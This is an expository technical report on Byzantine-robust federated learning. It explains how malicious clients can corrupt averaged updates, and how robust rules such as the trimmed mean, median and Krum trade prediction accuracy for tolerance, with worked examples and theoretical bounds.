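# The cost in prediction error of tolerating more malicious clients in federated learning

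## What can a malicious client do to federated learning, and what does it mean to tolerate one?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it is, such as on many phones or in many hospitals. The participants are called clients, and a central server coordinates them. The server never receives the data, so it cannot directly check whether a client's contribution is honest. It can protect the model by discarding or down-weighting contributions that look extreme, but the more malicious clients it is designed to tolerate, the more contributions it discards. Some of these come from honest clients, so the model's predictions tend to get worse.

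### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of each training round, the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called the parameters $w$. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data by gradient descent. It computes the gradient, the direction in which its loss (a score of how badly the model fits the data) rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. It usually repeats this many times before sending the result back. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

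In the simplest version each client computes a single gradient $g_i$ per round and sends only that. If all $n$ clients take part and each holds the same number $s$ of data points, the server's step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{n},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Much of the theory works with this version. Practical systems prefer many local steps because phones have slow uploads, and McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 that way. The defences work on either kind of message, a gradient or an updated model. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the problems of a real deployment, and left them for others to solve.

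### The Byzantine client

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. It now describes any component of a computer system that may behave arbitrarily, so a Byzantine client may send the server any vector. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also lets these clients collude and gives them full knowledge of the system, including the server's rule and the honest clients' messages. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) further allows a different set of clients to be Byzantine in every round. The actual number of Byzantine clients is $f$, and their fraction is $\alpha = f/n$. The server is not told which clients are Byzantine, and usually is not told how many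 there are.

This is deliberately a worst case, and weaker attackers exist. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) ranks them by what they can do. The weakest is a faulty sensor with no intent behind it. Next is a client that falsifies its training data once, before training starts, then one that falsifies its data afresh each round after looking at the current model, then one that skips the training step and uploads whatever it likes. Pillutla and colleagues reserve the word "Byzantine" for a client that can also cheat in the cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server. Most other authors use it for any client that uploads whatever it likes.

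Whether a defence is worth having depends on the kind of attacker. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* covers clients that can only attach wrong labels to their training examples. Against these clients, the plain average provably does better than the leading robust rules if the clients' data differ enough from one another. It loses this advantage against a true Byzantine client.

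### Why one client can break an average

Suppose the server combines the messages $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. A plain average is the case where every weight is $1/n$. Client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector $U$ of its own choosing. Blanchard and colleagues point out that it only has to send

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

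The other terms cancel, and the server's result is exactly $U$. With ten clients, nine of whom honestly send the number 1, an attacker who wants the average to be −5 sends −59. Adding more honest clients does not help, since the attacker can send a number of larger magnitude. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero only if it knew which client was the attacker.

An attacker who cannot see the other messages cannot be this precise, but can still ruin the average by sending enormous values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few clients sending moderate values, which are hard to spot, can also cause a significant loss of performance.

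### The main robust rules

The standard defence replaces the average with an aggregation rule whose result a minority of clients cannot shift arbitrarily far. Four such rules recur in the literature.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, in the form Yin and colleagues use, treats each coordinate of the messages (each number in the list) separately. For each coordinate, the server sorts the $n$ values, removes the $\hat f$ largest and the $\hat f$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n - 2\hat f$. This trims a fraction $\beta = \hat f/n$ from each end, or $2\beta$ in total. In the example above, $\hat f = 1$ is enough, because the server removes the −59 and one honest 1, and the remaining values average 1.

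The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate. It amounts to trimming everything but the middle one or two values.

The geometric median treats each message as a whole. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance $\sum_i \|z - x_i\|$ to the messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Because the distances are not squared, a faraway message has less influence than it does on the plain average, which minimizes the total squared distance.

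Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one client's message and discards the rest. It scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - \hat f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the message with the lowest score. Counting only the nearest neighbours guards against collusion. If the score counted all the messages, most of the attackers could send vectors far off to one side to shift the centre of the whole group, and one last attacker could send a vector at the new centre, which Krum would then select. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring messages. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

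The trimmed mean and Krum both have a setting, $\hat f$, that someone must choose before training starts. The two medians have no such setting and always guard against almost half the clients being malicious.

### What tolerating $\hat f$ clients means

A server that ignored every message and always output zero would be perfectly immune to attack, as Yin and colleagues remark, and of no use to anyone. So a useful definition has to compare the rule's output with what the honest clients sent. The one in common use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule $A$ tolerates $\hat f$ Byzantine clients if there is a finite number $\kappa$ such that, for any messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n - \hat f$ of them,

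$$\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the messages in $S$. The left side is the squared aggregation error, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance among the messages in $S$. The condition has to hold for every such set because any of them might be the honest one. If the honest clients all send the same vector, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector. If they disagree, the attackers get some room, and the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ sets how much. Bareilles and colleagues tighten this by defining the coefficient as the worst-case ratio itself, so that each rule has a single value.

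Tolerance in this sense is weaker than the everyday word suggests. Attackers may still shift the result. They just cannot shift it without limit.

No rule can give even this guarantee once half the clients are Byzantine. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove a version of this with two clients, one of them Byzantine, and a single parameter. Suppose an algorithm always outputs a value within $\epsilon$ of the one that best fits the honest client's data. Client 1's data is best fit by $x_1$. Client 2 follows the protocol, but as if its data were best fit by $x_1 + 2\epsilon + \delta$, for some small positive $\delta$. The server cannot tell which client is honest, so its output must lie within $\epsilon$ of both values. This is impossible for any $\epsilon$, because the values are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. The same construction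 extends to more clients. The lemma covers deterministic algorithms, but choosing between the two values at random would not guarantee an error within $\epsilon$ either.

It is worth noticing that the attacker in this proof sends nothing odd. There is no outlier to remove, just two equally large camps.

Some guarantees tolerate fewer attackers than the upper limit of just under half the clients. Krum's original proof requires $2\hat f + 2 < n$, so with ten clients it covers at most three attackers, while the upper limit is four. Differences among honest clients' data can lower the number further.

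### More attackers, or more tolerance?

The operator chooses the tolerance $\hat f$ but cannot control the actual number of attackers $f$. At a given tolerance, more attackers do more damage. Raising the tolerance also reduces accuracy, even when there are no attackers, because trimming removes honest values too.

Papers often set $\hat f = f$. The analysis by Allouah and colleagues, for instance, uses one letter for both. This is reasonable for studying how well a rule can possibly do, but if error rises as the two numbers increase together, the results cannot show which of them causes the increase.

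Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, vary them separately. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The Byzantine clients uploaded random noise. When the clients held moderately different mixes of classes, test accuracy came out as follows:

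| Attackers $f$ | Tolerance $\hat f$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.76% |
| 0 | 4 | 76.80% |
| 4 | 4 | 74.19% |
| 4 | 0 | 10.11% |

An experiment that always set $\hat f = f$ would have compared the top row with the third and reported a loss of 4.57 points. Of that, 1.96 points come from the tolerance alone, with nobody attacking. The other 2.61 come from the attackers, and since random noise is a crude attack, a cleverer one might well do more damage. The bottom row shows why tolerance is needed, because with four attackers and no trimming, the model does no better than chance.

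The two effects are not always additive. When Chen and colleagues gave the clients very different data, raising $\hat f$ from 0 to 4 with no attackers cut accuracy from 65.61% to 48.47%, but replacing four honest clients with attackers raised it to 54.58%. The attackers' noise probably fell at the extremes, so trimming removed it in place of some honest values.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that even with no malicious clients ($f = 0$), the worst-case aggregation error grows with the number of Byzantine clients a rule can tolerate ($\hat f$). The rest of this report is mainly about the error added by raising $\hat f$, rather than the error caused by facing more attackers. The operator chooses $\hat f$, and the added error is present even when nobody attacks.

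### What papers measure in place of prediction error

Prediction error is the trained model's error on new data. Proofs seldom bound it directly, and results in this field use several other measures, some much more closely related to prediction error than others.

Aggregation error is the furthest away. It describes the arithmetic of a single round and involves no predictions at all. It matters because it enters every step of training. For gradient descent with a rule of coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the best model found satisfies

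$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat w)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(w_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the honest clients' average training loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest possible value, $w_0$ the starting model and $L$ a bound on how quickly gradients change. $G^2$ is the heterogeneity, a bound on how far honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ. The second term fades with more training. The first does not, so a larger $\kappa$ leaves a weaker guarantee however long training runs.

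The left side of that bound is the squared gradient norm, another common measure. Theorists use it because finding the lowest point of a neural network's loss is computationally intractable in general, but finding a point where the loss is flat is not. Since the loss can be flat without being low, theorists often also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss is at most $\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\|^2 / 2\mu$ for some constant $\mu > 0$. Even then, the result applies only to the loss on data the clients already hold.

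Distance to the best parameters gets closer, if "best" refers to new data. Yin and colleagues define $w^*$ as the parameters that minimise the expected loss $R$ on a fresh data point, and measure $\|w - w^*\|$. When $R$ is smooth and its gradient is zero at $w^*$,

$$R(w) - R(w^*) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2,$$

an inequality that Pillutla and colleagues use for the same purpose. Halving the distance therefore cuts the bound on the extra prediction error to a quarter. The reverse does not hold in general. Two neural networks can have very different parameters and make identical predictions, so a large distance is not proof of bad predictions. Liu and colleagues nonetheless prefer distance to both loss and gradient, on the grounds that multiplying the loss by a constant changes those two and leaves the best parameters where they were.

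Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the model classifies correctly. One minus that share estimates prediction error, as long as the held-out examples resemble the data the model will be used on. The estimate is subject to sampling noise. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two settings is weak evidence of a real difference. Test accuracy also reflects only the attacks that the experimenters tried, whereas the theoretical bounds cover all attacks.

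Some theory addresses error on new data by bounding the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Attackers can widen this gap as well as disrupt training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that Byzantine clients widen it more than clients that only poison their data, whereas earlier theory had predicted equal damage. A small gradient on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a small prediction error, even when the proven bound on that gradient is tight.

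## How does trimming protect the average, and what does it throw away?

The trimmed mean is the easiest robust rule to reason about, because its only setting is the number of values it removes. If the sorted values of one coordinate are $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, the server's result for that coordinate is the average of those left after removing $\hat f$ from each end:

$$\frac{1}{n - 2\hat f} \sum_{i=\hat f+1}^{n-\hat f} x_{(i)}.$$

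Trimming with $\hat f = 0$ gives the plain average, and trimming with the largest $\hat f$ that leaves any values gives the median. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes the settings in between as different trade-offs between bias (error in a consistent direction) and variance (random scatter).

Operators who set the amount of trimming as a fraction $\beta$ of the $n$ clients have to round $n\beta$ to a whole number. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* rounds down, so with nine clients, $\beta = 10\%$ removes nobody and gives no protection.

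### The guarantee

If the server removes at least as many values from each end as there are attackers ($\hat f \ge f$, or equivalently $\beta \ge \alpha$), then every value it keeps lies between two honest values.

Every value the server keeps lies within the range of the honest values. This is true by definition if the kept value is honest. If it came from an attacker, the server removed $\hat f$ values from above it, and there are only $f - 1$ other attackers, so at least one of the removed values came from an honest client. The same argument applies to the values removed from below it. The average of the kept values therefore also lies within the honest range.

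If $\hat f < f$, the guarantee fails. All $f$ attackers can send the same huge number $M$. The server removes $\hat f$ copies, but at least one survives and adds $M/(n - 2\hat f)$ to the result, which the attackers can make as large as they like. The breakdown point of the trimmed mean is therefore essentially $\beta$, and withstanding a larger share of attackers requires trimming more.

### An example with eleven clients

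Suppose that in some coordinate seven honest clients report 0, three honest clients report 10, and one attacker reports 1000. The honest average, which the server would like to recover, is 3. Here is what it gets instead, along with the results if the attacker sends −1000 or is absent:

| Removed at each end, $\hat f$ | Attacker sends 1000 | Attacker sends −1000 | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6 | −88.2 | 3 |
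| 1 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trimming one value from each end removes the 1000. Trimming more adds no protection, because there is only one attacker.

The last column shows the effect of trimming when nobody attacks. Each increase of 1 in $\hat f$ removes one more 0 and one more 10. Because there are more than twice as many zeros as tens, this lowers the average. At $\hat f = 3$ all the tens are gone, and the server's result is the same as if the three clients that reported 10 had also reported 0.

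With the attacker at 1000, the error falls from 0.33 at $\hat f = 1$ to 0.14 at $\hat f = 2$, then rises to 1 and then 3. The attacker fills one of the top places that the server trims anyway, so the server keeps one more 10 than it would without the attacker. At $\hat f = 2$, this happens to raise the average enough to cancel most of the downward drift. Something similar probably happened in the experiment by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy rose when attackers replaced honest clients.

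Nobody can count on this, though, because the attacker chooses which value to send, and −1000 is worse for the server. Since the trimmed mean never falls when one client's value rises, any other value the attacker sends gives a result between those two columns. The worst error this attacker can cause is therefore 0.78 at $\hat f = 1$, then 1.57, 3 and 3. The worst error never falls as $\hat f$ increases, consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues that the worst-case error grows with tolerance.

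Once $\beta \ge \alpha$, the remaining error has three parts, which behave differently as the system grows: noise from averaging fewer values, bias from attackers who stay inside the honest range, and bias from cutting unusual honest clients.

### Noise from averaging fewer values

The numbers in the example are fixed, but in training each client computes its gradient from a limited number of data points, so honest clients' messages also differ by chance. Averaging $n$ independent values with standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/n$, but trimming makes this reduction smaller.

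Trimming 10% of the values from each end does much less harm than losing 20% of the clients, because the removed values still help determine which values count as the middle.

Statisticians measure the loss as efficiency: the share of the clients that a plain average would need in order to be equally precise. For a large number of normally distributed values, *The asymptotic variance of trimmed mean of a normal(0,1) distribution* gives the formula. The variance of the trimmed mean is $V(\beta)\,\sigma^2/n$, where

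$$V(\beta) = \frac{2\left[\int_0^{q} t^2 \varphi(t)\,dt + \beta q^2\right]}{(1-2\beta)^2}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $q$ is the point that a standard normal value exceeds with probability $\beta$. The numerator is the variance that the values would have if the server moved the extreme ones in to the cut-off point instead of removing them. Efficiency is $1/V(\beta)$, which works out as follows:

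| Trimmed at each end, $\beta$ | Values kept | Variance relative to plain average | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 1.026 | 97.4% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.060 | 94.3% |
| 25% | 50% | 1.195 | 83.7% |
| Median | the middle one or two | 1.571 | 63.7% |

*Notes on robust statistics* (2025) lists the same efficiencies for 10% trimming and for the median, whose exact limit is $2/\pi$. According to *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024), the median wastes about 36% of its data. The loss is somewhat smaller with few clients, and the median's efficiency is about 74% when there are three. *New Techniques for High-Contrast Imaging with ADI* (2012), an astronomy paper, derives the efficiency of trimmed means for finite numbers of values.

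The typical size of an error scales with the square root of the variance, so even these figures overstate the loss. Trimming 10% from each end raises the typical error from noise by 3%, trimming 25% raises it by 9%, and taking the median raises it by 25%. According to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), the statistician John Tukey, an early champion of trimming, saw little point in measuring efficiency more precisely than to within 10% of its value. By that standard, the losses at 5% and 10% trimming are close to negligible.

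Normal data are also the best case for the plain average. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) describes a calculation by Tukey in which up to 10% of the values come from a normal distribution three times as wide as that of the rest. At 10%, the plain average's efficiency falls to about 70%, below the median's. A mean with 6% trimming stays above about 95% efficiency over the whole range from 0 to 10%. Light trimming can therefore make the result less noisy even without an attacker, if honest clients occasionally send extreme values.

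Moving the extreme values inward cannot increase the variance, so the numerator of the formula is at most $\sigma^2$ for other distributions as well. The efficiency relative to the plain average is therefore at least $(1-2\beta)^2$, provided the cut does not fall in a gap between groups of values. This minimum is 64% for 10% trimming but only 25% for 25% trimming. Bickel and Lehmann, in *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location*, compared three broad classes of estimator and found that only trimmed means and certain other weighted quantiles were both robust and guaranteed to have high efficiency relative to the plain average for any distribution.

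At a fixed $\beta$, the variance of the noise is proportional to $1/n$, just as for the plain average, so adding enough clients can fully offset the noise.

### Attackers inside the honest range

If the attacker in the example had sent 10 instead of 1000, as three of the honest clients did, every result from $\hat f = 1$ onwards would have been the same, because the trimmed mean does not depend on how far out a removed value was. The remaining bias is hard to get rid of because the server cannot screen out a 10 as implausible without also screening out honest clients.

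*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which such an attacker does lasting damage. Two honest clients and one attacker train a model with a single parameter, $w$. The honest clients' losses are $\tfrac12(w-c)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+c)^2$, so their average is lowest at $w = 0$. Training starts at $w = c$. One honest client is already at its own optimum and sends $c$, while the other takes a step towards $-c$ and sends a lower value. The attacker also sends $c$. Because two of the three messages equal $c$, the geometric median is $c$, and the next round starts from the same point. The trimmed mean with $\hat f = 1$ also stays at $c$, since it keeps only the middle of the three values. The average honest loss remains $c^2$, twice its lowest possible value, for as long as training continues.

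With more clients, attackers have less room to shift the average, but the shift can still be far larger than the noise. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are attackers, the honest messages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the server trims 10 values from each end. If all the attackers send very high values, the server averages roughly the highest 80 of the 90 honest values, which shifts the result by about $0.21\sigma$. The noise in a plain average of 100 honest clients is $0.1\sigma$, and 10% trimming would add only about $0.003\sigma$ to it. With 10,000 clients and the same fractions of attackers and trimmed values, the noise falls to about $0.01\sigma$, but the shift is still $0.21\sigma$.

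Yin and colleagues explain the lowest achievable error as a bias proportional to $\alpha$ plus an averaging effect that fades as $1/\sqrt{n}$, both multiplied by the typical spread $\sigma$ of a single client's message. In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) obtain bounds with the same two parts for losses that have saddle points, which are flat places that are not minima. If honest clients disagree only by chance, more data per client reduces the error attackers can cause, because $\sigma$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$.

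Trimming more than necessary does not always increase the bias from attackers. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, raising $\hat f$ from 10 to 25 cuts the largest shift from about $0.21\sigma$ to $0.15\sigma$, and the median cuts it to $0.14\sigma$. Normally distributed values crowd together near the centre, so moving a few places along the sorted list changes little. In the eleven-client example the values are not crowded like that, and the gap between the attacker's two best results widens from 1.11 to 1.43 to 2 before it closes at $\hat f = 4$. The bias comes mainly from the presence of attackers, while setting the tolerance too high adds error more through noise and, above all, through the removal of honest clients.

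### Honest clients who are unusual

Classical robust statistics mostly treats extreme values as mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, and aims to describe the bulk of the data. Hampel warned that these methods are unsuitable for estimating the average of a population whose members really do differ widely, and gave incomes as an example. Trimming the top earners makes the estimate of average income too low.

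Trimming can easily bias the result in federated learning, because the target is the average over all honest clients. If the three clients that report 10 are hospitals with a different mix of patients, their values are correct, and a server that trims them optimizes the model for the other seven.

Trimming can cause a large error even when there are no attackers. Suppose a share $\beta$ of the clients report the same high value and the rest report 0. Trimming removes the whole high-value group, and the resulting error is $\sqrt{\beta/(1-\beta)}$ times the standard deviation of the honest values. This is a third of a standard deviation at $\beta = 10\%$, 0.58 at 25%, and nearly a full standard deviation as $\beta$ approaches one half. The worst case over all possible data is at least this bad.

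Trimming can discard a client's contribution even when the client is not unusual overall. Suppose three honest clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the server trims the highest and lowest value in each coordinate. The clients' average is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, but trimming removes each client's only nonzero value, so the server gets $(0,0,0)$ and the model does not change.

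The trimmed mean can also become erratic when $\beta$ is close to the fraction of clients in a distinct group. For example, many clients might each have a 30% chance of reporting 10 and otherwise report 0, while the server trims 30% from each end. If slightly fewer than 30% report 10, the result is exactly 0. If slightly more do, the surplus 10s survive, each with two and a half times its normal weight. Stigler (1973), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean*, proved that the trimmed mean no longer follows a bell curve when the cut falls in a gap like the one between 0 and 10, and that inferences from it may be severely biased. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) recounts that Stigler proposed a smoothly trimmed mean, which avoids this problem for almost any distribution of interest.

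Adding more clients of the same kinds does not reduce the bias. With 7,000 zeros and 3,000 tens, trimming 30% from each end still gives 0, while the full average is 3. More data per client doesn't help either if the clients really differ, because each hospital's estimate only gets closer to that hospital's own value. If all clients draw from the same source, the bias does fade with more data per client. Each client's gradient is then an average over many similar points, and the distribution of these averages becomes nearly symmetric around the true value. Trimming a symmetric distribution causes no bias because the values removed from the two sides balance out.

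This assumes that the fractions stay fixed as the system grows. If the number of attackers stays fixed instead, new honest clients reduce every part of the added prediction error, because the server can trim a smaller share. With 70 honest zeros, 30 honest tens and one attacker at 1000, removing one value from each end gives an average of 3.03.

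## How fast does the error grow with the trimmed fraction when clients hold similar data?

Aggregation error in a single round matters only through its effect on the finished model. Yin and colleagues worked out that effect over a whole training run for the simplest case, where every data point on every client is drawn independently from the same distribution and honest clients' gradients therefore differ only by chance. Later analyses of trimming build on this result or try to improve on it.

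### From one round to a trained model

The theorem for the trimmed mean has three conditions. First, the trimmed fraction $\beta$ must be at least the fraction of malicious clients $\alpha$ and below one half by some positive margin $\epsilon$, so $\alpha \le \beta \le \tfrac12 - \epsilon$. Second, the expected loss on new data must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction at some minimum rate $\lambda$ and has a single lowest point $w^*$. Linear regression usually has this property, but neural networks do not. Third, the coordinates of the gradient must be sub-exponential, which means roughly that the probability of a very large value falls at least exponentially with its size.

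After enough rounds, the distance from the trained parameters to $w^*$ is then, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}\right).$$

This leaves out the number of parameters, logarithms, and constants that describe the loss and the spread of the gradients.

The term $1/\sqrt{ns}$ is the ordinary sampling error from the clients' $ns$ data points, which a plain average with no attackers would also have. In $\beta/\sqrt{s}$, the factor $1/\sqrt{s}$ is the typical spread of one client's gradient, which is an average over $s$ points. Adding clients at the same $\beta$ does not reduce this term. The factor $1/\epsilon$ comes from averaging fewer values. At the largest $\epsilon$ the condition allows, $\tfrac12 - \beta$, this factor is $2/(1-2\beta)$, or twice the reciprocal of the share of values that the server keeps.

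The proof is mostly counting. Take one coordinate, whose true value is $\mu$. Let $t$ be the distance from the honest clients' average to $\mu$, and $u$ the largest distance from any one honest value to $\mu$. The values that the server keeps are all the honest ones, minus the honest ones it trimmed, plus any attackers' values that survived. It trims at most $2\beta n$ honest values. At most $\alpha n \le \beta n$ attackers' values survive, and each of them lies within the honest range. Together these can move the total by at most $3\beta n u$, so the error is at most

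$$\frac{t + 3\beta u}{1 - 2\beta}.$$

Here $t$ is of order $1/\sqrt{ns}$ and $u$ of order $1/\sqrt{s}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses the same count in a lemma that requires only the average and range of the honest values and makes no assumption about their distribution.

The rest of the proof bounds how this error accumulates during training. With a step size of $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how quickly gradients change, a round with the exact gradient would multiply the distance to $w^*$ by at most $1 - \lambda/(L+\lambda)$. An aggregation error of size $\Delta$ adds at most $\Delta/L$ in each round. Over many rounds, the contribution of the starting distance shrinks toward zero and the added errors build up to at most $2\Delta/\lambda$, so a given aggregation error matters more when the loss has less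 curvature (smaller $\lambda$).

The bound on the extra loss on new data scales with the squared distance, so when the bound on distance rises tenfold, the bound on the extra loss rises a hundredfold. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues bound the extra loss directly, and that bound is roughly proportional to the expression above, not to its square. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they bound only the gradient norm.

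### The bound in numbers

Suppose 100 clients hold 100 data points each. With constants dropped and $\epsilon$ as large as possible, the bound comes out as follows:

| Trimmed at each end, $\beta$ | $\beta/\sqrt{s}$ | $1/\sqrt{ns}$ | $1/\epsilon$ | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.20 |
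| 40% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.50 |

Raising $\beta$ from 10% to 40% raises the bound tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, because the sum of the two terms grows by a factor of 2.5 and $1/\epsilon$ by a factor of 4. Only the ratios are meaningful, since the constants are missing. These ratios describe the guaranteed bound, and the actual error can grow much more slowly.

### When attackers cost more than chance

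If the server trims about as much as it needs to, $\beta$ is close to $\alpha$ and the term due to attackers is about $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$. This equals the sampling term when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of how much data each client has. That fraction is 10% for 100 clients and 1% for 10,000.

Below this crossover, sampling error is the larger term, and recruiting more clients reduces it. Above the crossover, new clients barely help unless they also lower the fraction of attackers. More data per client reduces both terms.

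The formula gives only a rough estimate of the crossover because it omits constants. With normally distributed messages and 100 clients, 4 or 5 attackers, about half as many as the formula gives, can cause a shift equal to the noise in a plain average.

Yin and colleagues adapt an argument from robust statistics to prove that, when estimating the mean of a normal distribution, no algorithm can achieve an error below order $\alpha/\sqrt{s} + 1/\sqrt{ns}$, however much the clients and the server communicate. The sampling term, $1/\sqrt{ns}$, is the standard limit for $ns$ data points. The attack term, $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$, comes from two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

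Suppose each client holds $s$ data points and is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$. The honest data have standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean either $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$. If the means are close, most datasets a client might hold are about equally likely under both. Attackers can cancel the remaining difference by submitting datasets that would be more common under $\mu_2$ when the mean is $\mu_1$, and vice versa. The server then receives messages with exactly the same distribution in both cases. Attackers can do this even when the means differ by $2\alpha\sigma/\sqrt{s}$, so any estimate is off by at least $\alpha\sigma/\sqrt{s}$ in one of the two cases. With $\sigma = 1$, 100 data points per client and 10% attackers, that error is 0.01. Adding more clients would not reduce it, because the distribution of messages would still be the same in both cases.

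### Trimming more than necessary

Operators rarely know $\alpha$, so they will often set $\beta$ too high. If $\beta = c\alpha$ for some fixed number $c$, the term $\beta/\sqrt{s}$ is $c$ times as large as it would be with $\beta = \alpha$, and the sampling term does not change. As long as $\beta$ stays well below one half, the trimmed mean's error remains within a constant factor of the best possible error.

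For example, with 10,000 clients, 1% of them attackers, and 100 data points per client, the bound with constants dropped is 0.0041 at $\beta = 1\%$ and 0.0063 at $\beta = 2\%$, so doubling the trimmed fraction raises the bound by about half. At $\beta = 40\%$ the bound is 0.41, a hundred times its value at 1%.

The assurance does not apply when there are no attackers, because $c\alpha$ is then zero for every $c$. In that case, for a fixed positive $\beta$, the upper bound levels off at order $\beta/\sqrt{s}$ as the number of clients grows, while the lower bound keeps falling as $1/\sqrt{ns}$. Yin and colleagues warn that setting $\beta$ too high may loosen the bound and worsen performance.

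I would put the weight on "may".

Neither bound proves that a system without attackers loses accuracy as the trimmed fraction $\beta$ rises. The upper bound gives only a maximum, and the actual error may be smaller. The lower bound depends on the actual fraction $\alpha$ of malicious clients, not on $\beta$.

### Where the bound overstates the loss

The table's steep rise towards $\beta = \tfrac12$ reflects the proof rather than the actual error. Once $\beta \ge \alpha$, the trimmed mean always lies within the range of the honest clients' values, so its error in any coordinate is at most $u$. The bound $(t + 3\beta u)/(1-2\beta)$ exceeds $u$ when $\beta$ reaches 20%, and from there on it is weaker than the limit of $u$, which follows without any calculation.

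Below 20% trimming, the bound can still be far larger than the actual error, because the proof adds up the absolute values of the trimmed deviations. If honest data are symmetric and nobody attacks, those deviations cancel on average, so trimming adds noise but no bias. For normal data with $\sigma = 1$ and 100 clients holding 100 points each, the typical error in one coordinate rises by 15%, from about 0.0103 at 10% trimming to about 0.0118 at 40%, while the bound rises tenfold.

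When the data are moderately skewed, trimming averages of $s$ points causes a bias of order $1/s$, which is smaller than the $1/\sqrt{s}$ in the bound.

### The median

The coordinate-wise median trims almost everything, so the bound for the trimmed mean is useless for it. Yin and colleagues give it a separate proof, which relies on client averages being close to normally distributed, and find an error of order

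$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}} + \frac{1}{s}.$$

The operator has no $\beta$ to set and does not need to know $\alpha$. Even such heavy trimming has a bound this small, which is further evidence that trimming itself does not cause the blow-up near $\beta = \tfrac12$.

The extra $1/s$ term is a bias that arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This term is no larger than the sampling term when each client has at least as many data points as there are clients. But with 10,000 clients and 100 points each, it is 0.01 and the sampling term is 0.001. The median is therefore a poor choice for a system of many phones with little data on each, and recruiting more phones would not remove the bias. The trimmed mean's bound has no such term and is still informative when each client holds only a few points.

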